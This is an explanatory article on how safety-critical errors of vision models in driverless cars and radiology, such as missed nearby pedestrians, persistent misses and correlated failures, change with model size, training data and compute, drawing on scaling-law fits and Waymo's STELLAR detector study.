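# How the safety-relevant errors of vision models change with model size, data and compute

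## Perception models, scale and the errors that matter for safety

A perception model is a machine-learned program that identifies what is present and where in camera, lidar, radar or medical images. Driverless cars use such models to find other road users, and hospitals use them to find tumours in scans. Developers have made the models more accurate largely by enlarging them and training them on more images. The gains have been regular enough for researchers to fit curves, known as scaling laws, which usually describe average error. Safety depends on a smaller set of errors, such as failing to detect a pedestrian until the car is too close to stop, and these may not fall at the same rate as the average. Most of the measurements come from driving, and some come from medical imaging.

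### One street scene, three kinds of model

A car's front camera captures a street at dusk, with a van at the kerb, a cyclist ahead and a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. An image classifier assigns the whole frame one label from a fixed list, such as "city street", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. That label can be correct without giving any information about the pedestrian. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a confidence score, such as 0.97 for the van, 0.88 for the cyclist and 0.41 for the pedestrian. A vision-language model (VLM) takes the frame and a written question, such as "Is anyone about to enter the road?", and produces a sentence. The sentence may leave out the pedestrian or put them on the wrong side of the street, and scoring it is harder than matching boxes.

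Detectors for driving often work in three dimensions. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from the driverless-car company Waymo. Its detection task is to draw an upright box around every vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign. Each box is described by seven numbers, which give its centre in three dimensions, its length, width and height, and its heading. The inputs come from five cameras and five lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Waymo model that adds radar and a stored map of surfaces, and merges all the inputs into one top-down view before it outputs boxes. In a typical driving system a tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into moving objects, and a planner decides on steering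 and braking.

### Parameters, data and compute

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training data are the examples used to adjust them, usually images labeled by people or other models. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic involved, which researchers often count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Li and colleagues trained models of 25 to 483 million parameters on up to about 50 million driving examples, with a total compute budget of more than 10²² FLOPs. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers of five million to two billion parameters on one million to three billion images. They measured compute in core-days, each equal to one day of work by one core of a Google TPU chip, and their runs took from under one core-day to over 10,000.

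"Scale" can mean model size, data or compute, and these are hard to separate. A larger model uses more arithmetic per example, so a small and a large model trained on the same data usually differ in compute as well.

Inference compute is the arithmetic that a finished model needs for each new input. It matters more in a car than in a data centre because the system must keep up with the camera, which at ten frames per second leaves about a tenth of a second per frame. Developers can therefore train a large model and then teach a smaller one to reproduce its outputs, which is called distillation. Li and colleagues use it to improve smaller variants of their model that need less compute. Scaling results for the largest model may therefore not apply to the one used in the vehicle.

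### How researchers count errors

The basic measure for a classifier is its error rate, the share of images it labels incorrectly. A detector can make two kinds of error, which have to be counted separately. A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the model does not report. A false detection, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist.

Both counts depend on a rule for matching predicted boxes to objects. Under the usual rule, which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) give in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, a predicted box matches a true one if the area where they overlap, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Other tests use the distance between box centres. With a limit of two metres, a car that the model places 2.1 metres from its true position counts as a miss, though Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based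 Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that a real planner could cope with the offset.

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the model reports:

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

recall = correct detections / (correct detections + misses)

The miss rate is one minus recall. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector reports 90, of which 80 are real. Precision is then 80/90, or 0.89, recall is 0.80 and the miss rate is 0.20. The user can trade precision against recall by moving the confidence threshold, below which the system discards a box. A lower threshold might yield 150 boxes with 92 real pedestrians, which raises recall to 0.92 but lowers precision to 0.61. In the street scene, the system discards the pedestrian box with confidence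 0.41 at a threshold of 0.5 but keeps it at 0.3.

Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number. The tester varies the threshold, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. On the 0-to-100 scale of Sun and colleagues,

AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. Their variant APH also weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading, since a car that points the wrong way in the model's output will seem about to drive the wrong way. The mean of AP over all object classes is mean average precision, or mAP, which *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) describes as the most common measure for detectors. A car, however, runs at one threshold at a time, and AP averages over many at which nobody would drive.

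### The general form of a scaling law

A scaling law relates one of these error measures to scale. Its basic form is

E = a·x^(−b) + c.

Here E is the error and x is the number of parameters, the number of training examples or the training compute. The constant c is the error floor, which the fit predicts for unlimited x. The rest of the error, a·x^(−b), is the part that scale can remove. The factor a is the size of that part at x = 1, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as x grows.

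As an invented example, let x be the number of training images in millions, with a = 0.20, b = 0.30 and c = 0.05. The error is then 25% with one million images, 15% with ten million, 10% with a hundred million and 7.5% with a billion. Each tenfold increase halves the removable part of the error, so each lowers the total by less than the one before. The amount of extra data needed to halve the removable part depends heavily on the exponent, because x must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is about 10 for b = 0.30 and about 1,000 for b = 0.10.

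Without the floor c, the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Zhai and colleagues found such a line over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, but their largest models had higher error than it predicted, so they added c to describe the bend. They also added d to correct the fit at the low end of compute, giving E = a·(x + d)^(−b) + c, because even a model that always guesses the most common class is sometimes right. The floor is an extrapolation, and the fit alone does not reveal its cause. Wrong labels in the test set or objects that the sensors cannot resolve would produce one.

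E in the formula can be the error rate for one kind of case as well as an overall average. The miss rate for cars by day could follow one curve and the miss rate for pedestrians at night another, each with its own a, b and c. A benchmark average weights these curves by how often each case occurs in the test data, so the common cases largely determine the shape of the average curve.

### Why average error is not risk

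The mix of day and night scenes in a dataset can be very uneven. Of the 798 training scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset, Sun and colleagues recorded 646 by day, 79 at night and 73 around dawn. In the validation set, 23 of 202 scenes were recorded at night. If every scene counted equally, a model could get noticeably worse at night and still score higher overall because of a small improvement by day. Ordinary scores also give errors within a scene equal weight. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane and a car ten metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount.

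Engineers define risk differently. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, cite the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. For a perception model this becomes a sum over situations s:

risk = Σₛ fₛ · pₛ · Sₛ.

The frequency fₛ is how often the situation arises, for instance per million kilometres. The probability pₛ is the chance that the model makes a dangerous error in that situation, and the severity Sₛ is the expected harm when it does. Sₛ here includes the chance that somebody still brakes or swerves in time. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) account for that chance separately. For each hazard, they multiply exposure, the rate of dangerous misperceptions and the rate at which these end in a crash, then add up the results. They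 suggest running the calculation separately for each level of severity.

An invented example shows how average error and risk can diverge. A small and a large detector each have 100,000 road users to detect. Missing a car by day causes one unit of harm on average, and missing a pedestrian at night causes 50.

| | Encounters | Misses, small model | Misses, large model | Harm per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
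| Cars by day | 98,000 | 1,900 | 800 | 1 |
| Pedestrians at night | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Total misses | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) | |
| Total harm | | 6,900 | 10,800 | |

The average miss rate halves, but the harm rises by more than half. With these counts, harm rises whenever missing a pedestrian at night is more than 11 times as harmful as missing a car in the daytime. In a milder and probably more realistic case, the large model misses 900 cars and 100 pedestrians at night, the same number of pedestrians as the small model. The average error still halves, but the harm falls by only about 14%, from 6,900 to 5,900.

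Tests on real detectors show the two quantities diverging, though less dramatically. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. They looked separately at clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, the distance they calculated a car would need for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a road with poor grip. The test set held 348 of these and 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians farther away, and the usual benchmark score mostly followed performance on the distant group. On that score, FPN-ResNet-50 ranked last of the four designs and MDLA-UP-34 second. For nearby pedestrians, when only detections unrelated to any real pedestrian counted as false, FPN-ResNet-50 ranked second and MDLA-UP-34 last. One design led on both measures, so the usual score still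 had some value as a guide. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, compared nine detectors and likewise found that in several settings the detectors with the best benchmark scores were not the preferable ones once dangerous objects counted for more.

Medical imaging has the same difficulty. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) describe a scan in which an algorithm finds nearly all the diseased voxels (three-dimensional pixels) but misses whole lesions. One large lesion makes up most of the diseased volume, so missing the small ones hardly affects the score. When testers know how much worse one kind of error is than another, they can weight the score accordingly. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives the example of a miss that is five times as bad as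 a false alarm.

### What makes an error dangerous

Kaul and colleagues examined three object-detection systems on two public driving datasets and estimated how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical event. The system that combined camera and lidar produced by far the fewest phantom objects, but the largest share of its misses fell into the most urgent class. The researchers suggest this is because a detector finds the easy objects first and leaves the hard ones. The counts of urgent misses are upper limits because the calculation ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars classed as critical were outside the vehicle's path.

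The second property is how long an error persists. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car travels 1.4 metres during a one-frame miss, and a tracker can bridge the gap using earlier frames. During a two-second miss the car travels about 28 metres, which may be the whole distance available for stopping. Salay and colleagues analysed the case of a stopped car ahead, with a lidar detector running at ten frames per second and a top speed of 40 km/h. Their tracker lost an object after nine missed frames in a row. In the worst case, a 0.48-second gap in braking, or five more missed frames, then led to a collision, so a crash required at least 14 missed frames.

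The detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of single frames, but the chance of 20 misses in a row depends on whether misses are independent from frame to frame. If they were, the chance would be 0.05²⁰, or roughly 10⁻²⁶. If whatever hides the object in one frame hides it in all of them, the chance is 5%. Salay and colleagues assumed independence for typical cars and warned that the assumption fails for unusual ones, which a detector is likely to keep missing after the first miss. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that trackers commonly rely on the same assumption. Kaul and colleagues show long errors in recorded data, where one system missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds and another reported a phantom object for 19.

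Frame-by-frame scores can hide a run of missed detections. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car approaching an intersection while its detector misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, a safety score based on the missed vehicle falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector handles everything else well.

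An error is worse when the detector is highly confident, because the planner gets no warning. If the detector reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.41, the planner has a reason to slow down, but it has none if the detector labels the same pedestrian a signpost with a score of 0.95. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) therefore treats confident wrong outputs as the hazard. Low confidence in correct outputs makes the vehicle overcautious and less available for its task.

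The last property is whether the backup system makes the same error. If two systems each fail in 1% of cases, independently of each other, both fail in 0.01% of cases. With failure probability p and a correlation ρ between the failures, the joint probability is p² + ρ·p·(1 − p). A correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 0.6%, sixty times as much, which removes most of the benefit of the second system. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured correlations close to 0.60 even between networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting values. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Their tests used small academic image sets, so the figure may not carry over to cars, but the result shows that separately trained networks can share many of their errors.

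A scaling law for average error does not directly show whether misses of nearby pedestrians, long runs of misses, confident mistakes and shared failures decline with scale, or how fast. Larger models, more data and more compute could reduce each of the four at a different rate, or leave some unchanged.

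## How average error falls with model size, data and compute

Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that the error of neural networks falls as a power law in the amount of training data across many vision, language and speech tasks. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) note that the earlier team needed a lot of computation to search for a good model at large data sizes, and that the resulting curves did not predict the error of a model chosen in advance.

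Rosenfeld and colleagues varied model and data together. For ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, they took a network of 25.5 million parameters and shrank it in steps of four, down to about 6,000 parameters. They cut the 1.2 million training images in steps of two, down to about 19,000. They did the same for five smaller image datasets and three language datasets, and fitted each grid of results with a joint law:

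E(n, m) = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c.

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters and c is the error floor. Another factor describes the smallest models and datasets, where the network does little better than guessing. The law was tested by fitting it to small configurations, with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and using it to predict the error of larger ones. On ImageNet the predictions were off by less than 5% of the true value on average, or about one percentage point for an error rate of 24%. The paper leaves open why error follows this form. One proposed explanation is that larger training sets cover increasingly rare cases.

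### Why data cannot stand in for model size

In the joint law, more data shrinks only the first term and more parameters shrink only the second. In an invented example, each term contributes 10 percentage points, the floor is 5 points and both exponents are 0.30, so the error is 25%. Ten times the data lowers it to 20% and a hundred times to 17.5%, but more data alone cannot bring it below 15%. Increasing both data and parameters tenfold lowers the error from 25% to 15%.

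Zhai and colleagues found this pattern in much larger models. They used Vision Transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches much as a language model processes words. They first trained, or "pre-trained", each model on JFT-3B, Google's large private collection of general images with about 30,000 kinds of label. They then froze the model and fitted a simple classifier on top with ten labeled ImageNet images per class. The table gives the ImageNet error of four models after four million pre-training steps, which covered about 16 billion images, counting repeats.

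| Model | Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 million | 48.4% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| S/16 | 22 million | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| B/16 | 86 million | 29.5% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| L/16 | 303 million | 32.8% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

Training on a hundred times more images made almost no difference to the smallest model's error. The same increase lowered L/16's error by over 14 points, but on 30 million images L/16 did worse than B/16, which has less than a third as many parameters. L/16 had reached 27.8% error on that small dataset after 400,000 steps, and further training raised its error by five points, as happens when a model starts to memorize its training images. With three billion images, the same extra training lowered its error from 23.2% to 18.5%.

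The small model, Ti/16, had a higher error than L/16 even after using more compute. Based on the per-image figures that Zhai and colleagues list, L/16 had used about a quarter less arithmetic after 60,000 steps than Ti/16 had after four million, but its error on the three-billion-image dataset was 33.1%, against 47.9% for Ti/16. Larger models also learn more from each image. Ti/16 had to see nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to reach the same error in this test, and about 20 times as many when the researchers retrained the whole network on ImageNet. A developer short of data can therefore make up some of the shortage with a larger model, until the model starts to memorize.

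A car's computer limits the size of the model it can run. If the model is already too small for its data, recording more driving will do little to reduce its average error.

### Error against training compute

Zhai and colleagues based their law relating error to compute on the best results for each compute budget, where model size and training length suit each other. The law describes only these results, so a team that uses ten times the compute on an unsuitable model will not get the improvement the law predicts.

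When they retrained the whole network on ImageNet, known as fine-tuning, the fit was

E = 0.26·(C + 0.01)^(−0.35) + 0.09,

with C in core-days. At this exponent, halving the removable part of the error takes about 7 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.35), or about 720 times as much. The floor of 9% makes progress on the total error much slower, as the values of the formula show.

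| Training compute (core-days) | Removable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The first tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 14 percentage points, and the last cuts it by half a point. Halving the total error from 20.6% to 10.3% takes about 500 times the compute. Under this law, the error can't halve again, because 5.2% is below the floor. The largest model, with nearly two billion parameters, reached an error of 9.55%, about half a point above the floor.

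The correction for low compute, d = 0.01, is too small. At zero compute the formula gives an error of about 139%, but random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong only 99.9% of the time. The formula summarizes Zhai and colleagues' runs and is not a theory of learning.

The test probably accounts for some of the floor, since ImageNet contains wrong and ambiguous labels, and Zhai and colleagues take their results as support for a performance ceiling on ImageNet. But the fitted floor rose to 12% with ten labeled images per class instead of full fine-tuning. It was 24% for models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a public set from which the researchers used up to 13 million images. The test photographs were the same in all three cases, so a large share of the higher floors must come from the training data and the method of adaptation, both of which a developer can change.

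### The 2025 fits on open data

JFT-3B is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the largest of these experiments. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared two training methods using public collections of about 1.4 billion captioned images. CLIP teaches a network to match images with their captions, and MaMMUT also teaches it to write the caption. They trained 15 model shapes, from about 60 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 11 amounts of data between 1.28 million and 3.07 billion image-caption pairs. They tested most models "zero-shot", meaning the model is given the names of the ImageNet classes as text and picks the one that best matches the picture, without training on ImageNet labels.

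Their law has the same form as that of Zhai and colleagues, E = A·(C + B)^(−α) + floor. For CLIP on the DataComp-1.4B collection, with compute C in billions of operations, A is 57.9, α is 0.227 and the floor is 11.1%. The published value of B is 18.4, which makes sense only as the natural logarithm of B, so B itself is about 10⁸. With that value, the formula gives an error of almost exactly 100% at zero compute. For MaMMUT, A is 80.0, α is 0.233 and the floor is 7.6%.

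The team also fine-tuned the models for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of a scene, which is closer to what a car or a surgeon needs. Segmentation error is one minus the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Fit | Exponent | Floor | Compute needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, fine-tuned | 0.35 | 9% | 7 times |
| Zhai and colleagues, ten labels per class | 0.32 | 12% | 9 times |
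| The same test, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.61 | 24% | 3 times |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, CLIP, zero-shot | 0.227 | 11.1% | 21 times |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, MaMMUT, zero-shot | 0.233 | 7.6% | 20 times |
| CLIP, segmentation | 0.209 | 46.8% | 28 times |
| MaMMUT, segmentation | 0.357 | 49.8% | 7 times |

A fit with a high exponent can still have a high error. The ImageNet-21k fit has the highest exponent in the table, but its error at 100 core-days is about 30%, compared with 26% on the same test after pre-training on JFT-3B, because it falls quickly toward a high floor. Nezhurina and colleagues make the same point about their own fits and compare the slopes of the curves at given budgets instead of their exponents. By that measure, MaMMUT improves faster than CLIP. CLIP is better at small budgets, and the curves for ImageNet cross between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ billion operations, so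 a team that tested both methods only on small models would pick CLIP even though MaMMUT is better at large budgets.

The segmentation floors of nearly 50% come from a set-up with small images (224 by 224 pixels) and a very simple output layer, and other set-ups may have lower floors. Fitted floors are also unstable, because over the range measured so far, a curve that falls steeply to a high floor can look much like one that falls gently to a low floor. When the researchers repeated the MaMMUT experiment with a constant learning rate, which takes less compute but gives somewhat worse models, the zero-shot floor rose from 7.6% to 19.8% and the exponent from 0.233 to 0.379.

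### Predicting runs left out of the fit

Nezhurina and colleagues tested their law by fitting it only to runs below a compute limit and predicting the errors of runs above it. For the largest MaMMUT model, which used nearly six times that limit, the law predicted an error of 20.3%, and the measured error was 20.6%. Without a floor, the formula predicted 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.2% to 17.8%. The interval missed the measured error because it covers uncertainty about the constants but not about the choice of formula.

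Even with the floor, four of the six measured accuracies fell outside their 95% intervals. All four were higher than predicted, with misses of at most 0.6 percentage points. Raising the compute limit, so that the fit included more runs, brought the CLIP predictions closer to the measured values. An error of one point is acceptable for choosing between training methods, but is far too large for predicting failure rates that must stay below one in a million. The extrapolation was also short, to only six times the compute.

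Repeated data also causes errors in such predictions. The law predicted an error of 18.0% for a MaMMUT model trained on 12.8 billion examples, but the model reached 19.7%. The collection holds only 1.4 billion different pairs, so each was used about nine times, while the law assumes mostly fresh data. Driving companies face a similar problem if they record many hours on the same streets, although none of these studies measured that case.

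### How the training data changes the curve

With the same model and compute, the choice of training dataset affected how quickly error fell. On ImageNet classification, error fell faster for models trained on DataComp-1.4B than for those trained on the same-sized Re-LAION-1.4B. On a test of finding the right image for a caption, Re-LAION was slightly ahead. A third dataset, DFN-1.4B, did best on both tests, though the team trained on it only up to 300 million examples. Its makers selected the images with a filter tuned on ImageNet and on the captioned photographs used in the second test, which may explain part of its lead. The best dataset for one task can therefore be ordinary for another, and a dataset selected with a benchmark in mind may perform better on that benchmark than in use.

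Cleaner and more uniform images can also make error fall faster. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports a data exponent of 0.62 for a standard image classifier, compared with the 0.35 that earlier work found for similar networks on ImageNet. Halving the error takes about three times as many images at 0.62 and about seven times as many at 0.35. The paper notes that ImageNet shows objects in natural surroundings and that about 5% of the labels in its early versions were wrong. Street scenes are more like ImageNet than like the plant images. The plant result covers only 900 to 9,000 images, so it is unclear how long error would keep falling this fast as more images are added.

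The training method also affects how quickly error falls. *Model Steering* (2025) describes a way to train CLIP models with guidance from an existing reference model. In its experiments, the ImageNet error of models trained this way fell faster with compute than that of models trained with ordinary CLIP. The fitted curve doesn't include a minimum error, so it is a weak basis for predictions far beyond the measured range.

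### Gains in pre-training that later tasks do not share

Most of these results concern ImageNet, and a developer of a perception model cares about some other task. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, asked how well gains in pre-training carry over. They collected the results of more than 4,800 experiments at Google, with models of ten million to ten billion parameters, and compared each model's accuracy on its pre-training task with its accuracy on more than 20 later tasks. If the gains carried over fully, a model close to perfect on the first task would be close to perfect on the others. For most tasks the accuracy leveled off well below 100%. The researchers described the relation with a formula like the scaling laws above:

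e(later) = k·e(pre-training)^α + e₀,

where e₀ is the error that would remain on the later task if the pre-training error fell to zero.

The remainder e₀ changed with the pre-training dataset and with the number of labeled examples for the later task, which should not happen if unclear labels in the later task were its only cause. Abnar and colleagues conclude that it reflects the mismatch between the two tasks as well as the difficulty of the later one. When they varied model size, data and training time separately, the results for a given task all fell on the same curve. Each input therefore helped the later task only as far as it improved pre-training accuracy, and none of them avoided the remainder.

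Classifying tissue in microscope images of the bowel was one of the tasks on which performance leveled off earliest. A classifier that used features from the fifth or sixth layer did better on these images than one that used the last layer before the output. The upper layers had specialized in distinguishing the kinds of objects in the pre-training photographs, which didn't help with tissue.

In the main experiments, each later task had between one and 25 labeled examples per class, and the pre-trained model stayed frozen. With more examples, e₀ fell, and the researchers note that pre-training itself helps less as labeled data for the task grows. The mismatch should therefore be a smaller problem for a company with millions of labeled street scenes, like those Li and colleagues used to train Waymo's detector, than for a hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease.

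### Chest X-rays

*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) measured data scaling in radiology, where a missed finding can directly harm a patient. The researchers, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, started with two public models already trained on X-rays: MedImageInsight (360 million parameters), which had learned to match images with text, and RAD-DINO (87 million), which had learned from images alone. They continued training both on sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, one million and 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. They then froze the models, trained a small classifier on top of each with a fixed set of labeled images, and tested it on 19 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib, and on the label "no finding".

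They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the AP used for detectors. They fitted a power law to the rise in this score rather than to the fall in error, so the exponents are not comparable with those above. The exponents were 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO, which imply slow progress. Ten times as many images multiplies MedImageInsight's score by 1.028, or about 1.4 points on a scale of 100, and RAD-DINO's by 1.009. Training on all 3.5 million X-rays raised MedImageInsight's average from 50.3 to 52.8. If the trend continued, raising its average to 60 would require tens of thousands of times as many images.

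Even this modest slope may overstate the effect of data. The researchers trained both models for the same time at each dataset size, but that time grew from 20 minutes for 30,000 images to almost 41 hours for 3.5 million, on 32 high-end chips. The largest dataset therefore came with over 100 times more compute than the smallest, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of data from that of compute. Some of the remaining error is also in the labels, which a language model extracted from the reports of radiologists, who disagree with one another.

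Scores for individual findings moved very differently from the average. MedImageInsight's score rose from 45.1 to 51.8 for rib fractures and from 76.8 to 81.6 for collapsed lungs, but only from 84.4 to 85.4 for fluid around the lungs. RAD-DINO's average rose from 49.6 to 50.4, but its score for a raised diaphragm fell from 41.7 to 40.1. On a separate public set of about 9,000 X-rays, RAD-DINO's average over seven findings fell from 60.2 to 57.7 after training on the full Mayo collection.

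The most safety-relevant test checked whether reports mentioned misplaced tubes and catheters, which a radiologist must report quickly. The researchers connected each model to a language model that wrote the reports. With the full dataset, RAD-DINO's F1 score rose from 30.2 to 41.3 and MedImageInsight's from 29.8 to 33.2. Most of the gain came early and scores then leveled off, probably because only about 12% of the cases used for this test involved a misplaced tube. Labels that stated only which tubes were present raised MedImageInsight's score to 37.2 on the same 3.5 million images. This was a larger gain than the images alone had produced, although the confidence intervals overlap. Ilse and colleagues estimate that raising average performance just by adding more images may take billions of X-rays, and they recommend that hospitals look for examples of the findings on which their models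 are weak.

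## Scaling three-dimensional object detection for driving

In a small test of data scaling released with the Waymo Open Dataset, Sun and colleagues trained the same lidar detector on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the training scenes. Its pedestrian score rose from 27.7 to 43.0 out of 100, so ten times as much data closed about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. Even the full training set held only about four and a half hours of driving.

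The score in that test was L2 APH, where L2 means that hard objects count as well as easy ones. An object is hard if labelers marked it as hard or if five or fewer lidar points fall on it. Objects with no lidar points do not count, so the score does not penalize a detector for missing a pedestrian whom the lidar cannot reach.

For STELLAR, published in May 2026, Li and colleagues had 169,000 hours of driving from more than ten US cities and varied both model size and the amount of data. They call it the first scaling study of driving perception, but there was at least one earlier attempt, by Yao and colleagues, which Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. That attempt used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about a hundred-thousandth of STELLAR's total, and its largest models overfitted, meaning they matched their training data too closely to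 do well on new data.

### Four inputs in one overhead view

STELLAR combines lidar, cameras, radar and a stored map. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures shape precisely, cameras read signs and the colors of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The model places all of this on one grid that shows the street from above. Each lidar point has a position in space, so the model can assign it directly to a grid cell. Radar returns are arranged by angle and distance, and a small network processes them as an image before the model transfers them to the grid.

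Camera images are harder to place, because a pixel gives a direction but no distance. For each part of the image, the model estimates the probability of each of a series of distances. It then spreads the image features along the line of sight in proportion to these probabilities and adds them to the cells below. If the distance estimate is wrong, the model adds a pedestrian's features to the wrong cell.

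The map consists of surfels, small coloured discs that together represent the surfaces of a street. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains how Waymo builds it. Waymo divides the street into 25-centimetre cubes and averages the lidar points and camera colours in each cube, from several drives if possible, into one disc. The map leaves out moving objects. The detector can then treat lidar points that match the stored road, kerb or hedge as background, while a few points that match nothing may be a distant car. In the paper's detector, surfels and a second type of reconstruction together raised the vehicle score from 83.1 to 85.9, but the pedestrian score only from 76.3 to 77.0.

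The extra inputs made a modest difference in STELLAR. A 96-million-parameter version scored 74.9 with lidar alone, 75.7 with lidar and cameras, and 76.1 with lidar, cameras and surfels. The Waymo Open Dataset contains no radar data, so these tests don't measure the effect of adding radar. Most of its scenes also come from daytime driving, so an average over them doesn't show how much one sensor helps when another detects almost nothing.

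### The part of the model that grows

The backbone, the large central network that processes the overhead grid, is a transformer introduced in *SWFormer* (Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2022). In a transformer, each element of the input draws information from the others according to learned weights. Doing this for every pair of cells would take too much computation. Most cells are empty, so SWFormer keeps only the occupied ones and groups them into windows of ten by ten cells, within which they exchange information. The network repeats this process on coarser versions of the grid. With the original 32-centimetre cells, a window at the coarsest level spans about 100 metres.

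After the backbone, a detection stage picks out the cells that probably belong to objects and produces a heatmap. Each cell's value estimates how likely an object's centre is to lie there. The model then computes a box at each peak.

Li and colleagues enlarged the backbone but kept the sensor networks unchanged. Their smallest model has 12 transformer layers with 128 numbers per cell. The largest has 36 layers with 384 numbers per cell, and its backbone contains over 90% of the parameters.

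### Labels from another model

The recordings contain 431 billion boxes, about 70 per lidar frame. People could not draw that many, so Waymo trained an automatic labeler on a subset that people had labeled and used it to label the rest. The labeler builds on a method from *MoDAR* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023).

Because the labeler runs after the drive, it can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If a van hides a pedestrian, the method predicts the pedestrian's position forward from earlier frames and backward from later ones, then gives the detector both predictions as additional points. In the published version, nine seconds of context on each side raised the vehicle score from 69.7 to 77.0 and the pedestrian score from 70.1 to 75.8. The labeler for STELLAR also uses other sensors and is probably better, but these scores suggest that it could still make many errors. STELLAR's first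 training stage uses only boxes that the labeler gave a confidence of at least 0.3. Objects that the labeler missed or scored lower are therefore never positive examples at this stage, and they are likely to be the difficult ones.

Training has three stages:

- Pre-training uses about 50 million recordings of ten seconds each, nearly all with automatic labels. The model gets one random frame and three earlier ones from each recording, and goes through the collection about once.
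- Mid-training uses 600,000 recordings that people labeled. It adds the surfel map and two extra tasks, which are to classify what occupies each grid cell and to locate lanes and road edges.
- Fine-tuning uses the 798 training scenes of the Waymo Open Dataset, so that the model suits the benchmark.

The 96-million-parameter model scored 66.8 when Li and colleagues trained it on the 798 scenes alone. Pre-training raised this to 71.5, mid-training on human labels raised it to 75.7, and the extra tasks added another 0.9. The human-labeled set is about an eightieth of the size of the automatically labeled set used for pre-training, but it added 4.2 points, compared with 4.7 from pre-training. Li and colleagues did not test mid-training without pre-training, so the human labels alone might have supplied some of those 4.7 points. For a developer who wants fewer errors, better labels look like a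 serious alternative to more recordings.

### Steady gains without a clean scaling law

Li and colleagues pre-trained models of five sizes on 3.2 million to 51.2 million examples and compared their loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Loss fell with every increase in model size or data, but the gains shrank, and the curves bent away from the straight lines that researchers often find for language models on logarithmic axes. The study gives no exponent or error floor for these curves, so they cannot be compared directly with the fits for image classifiers.

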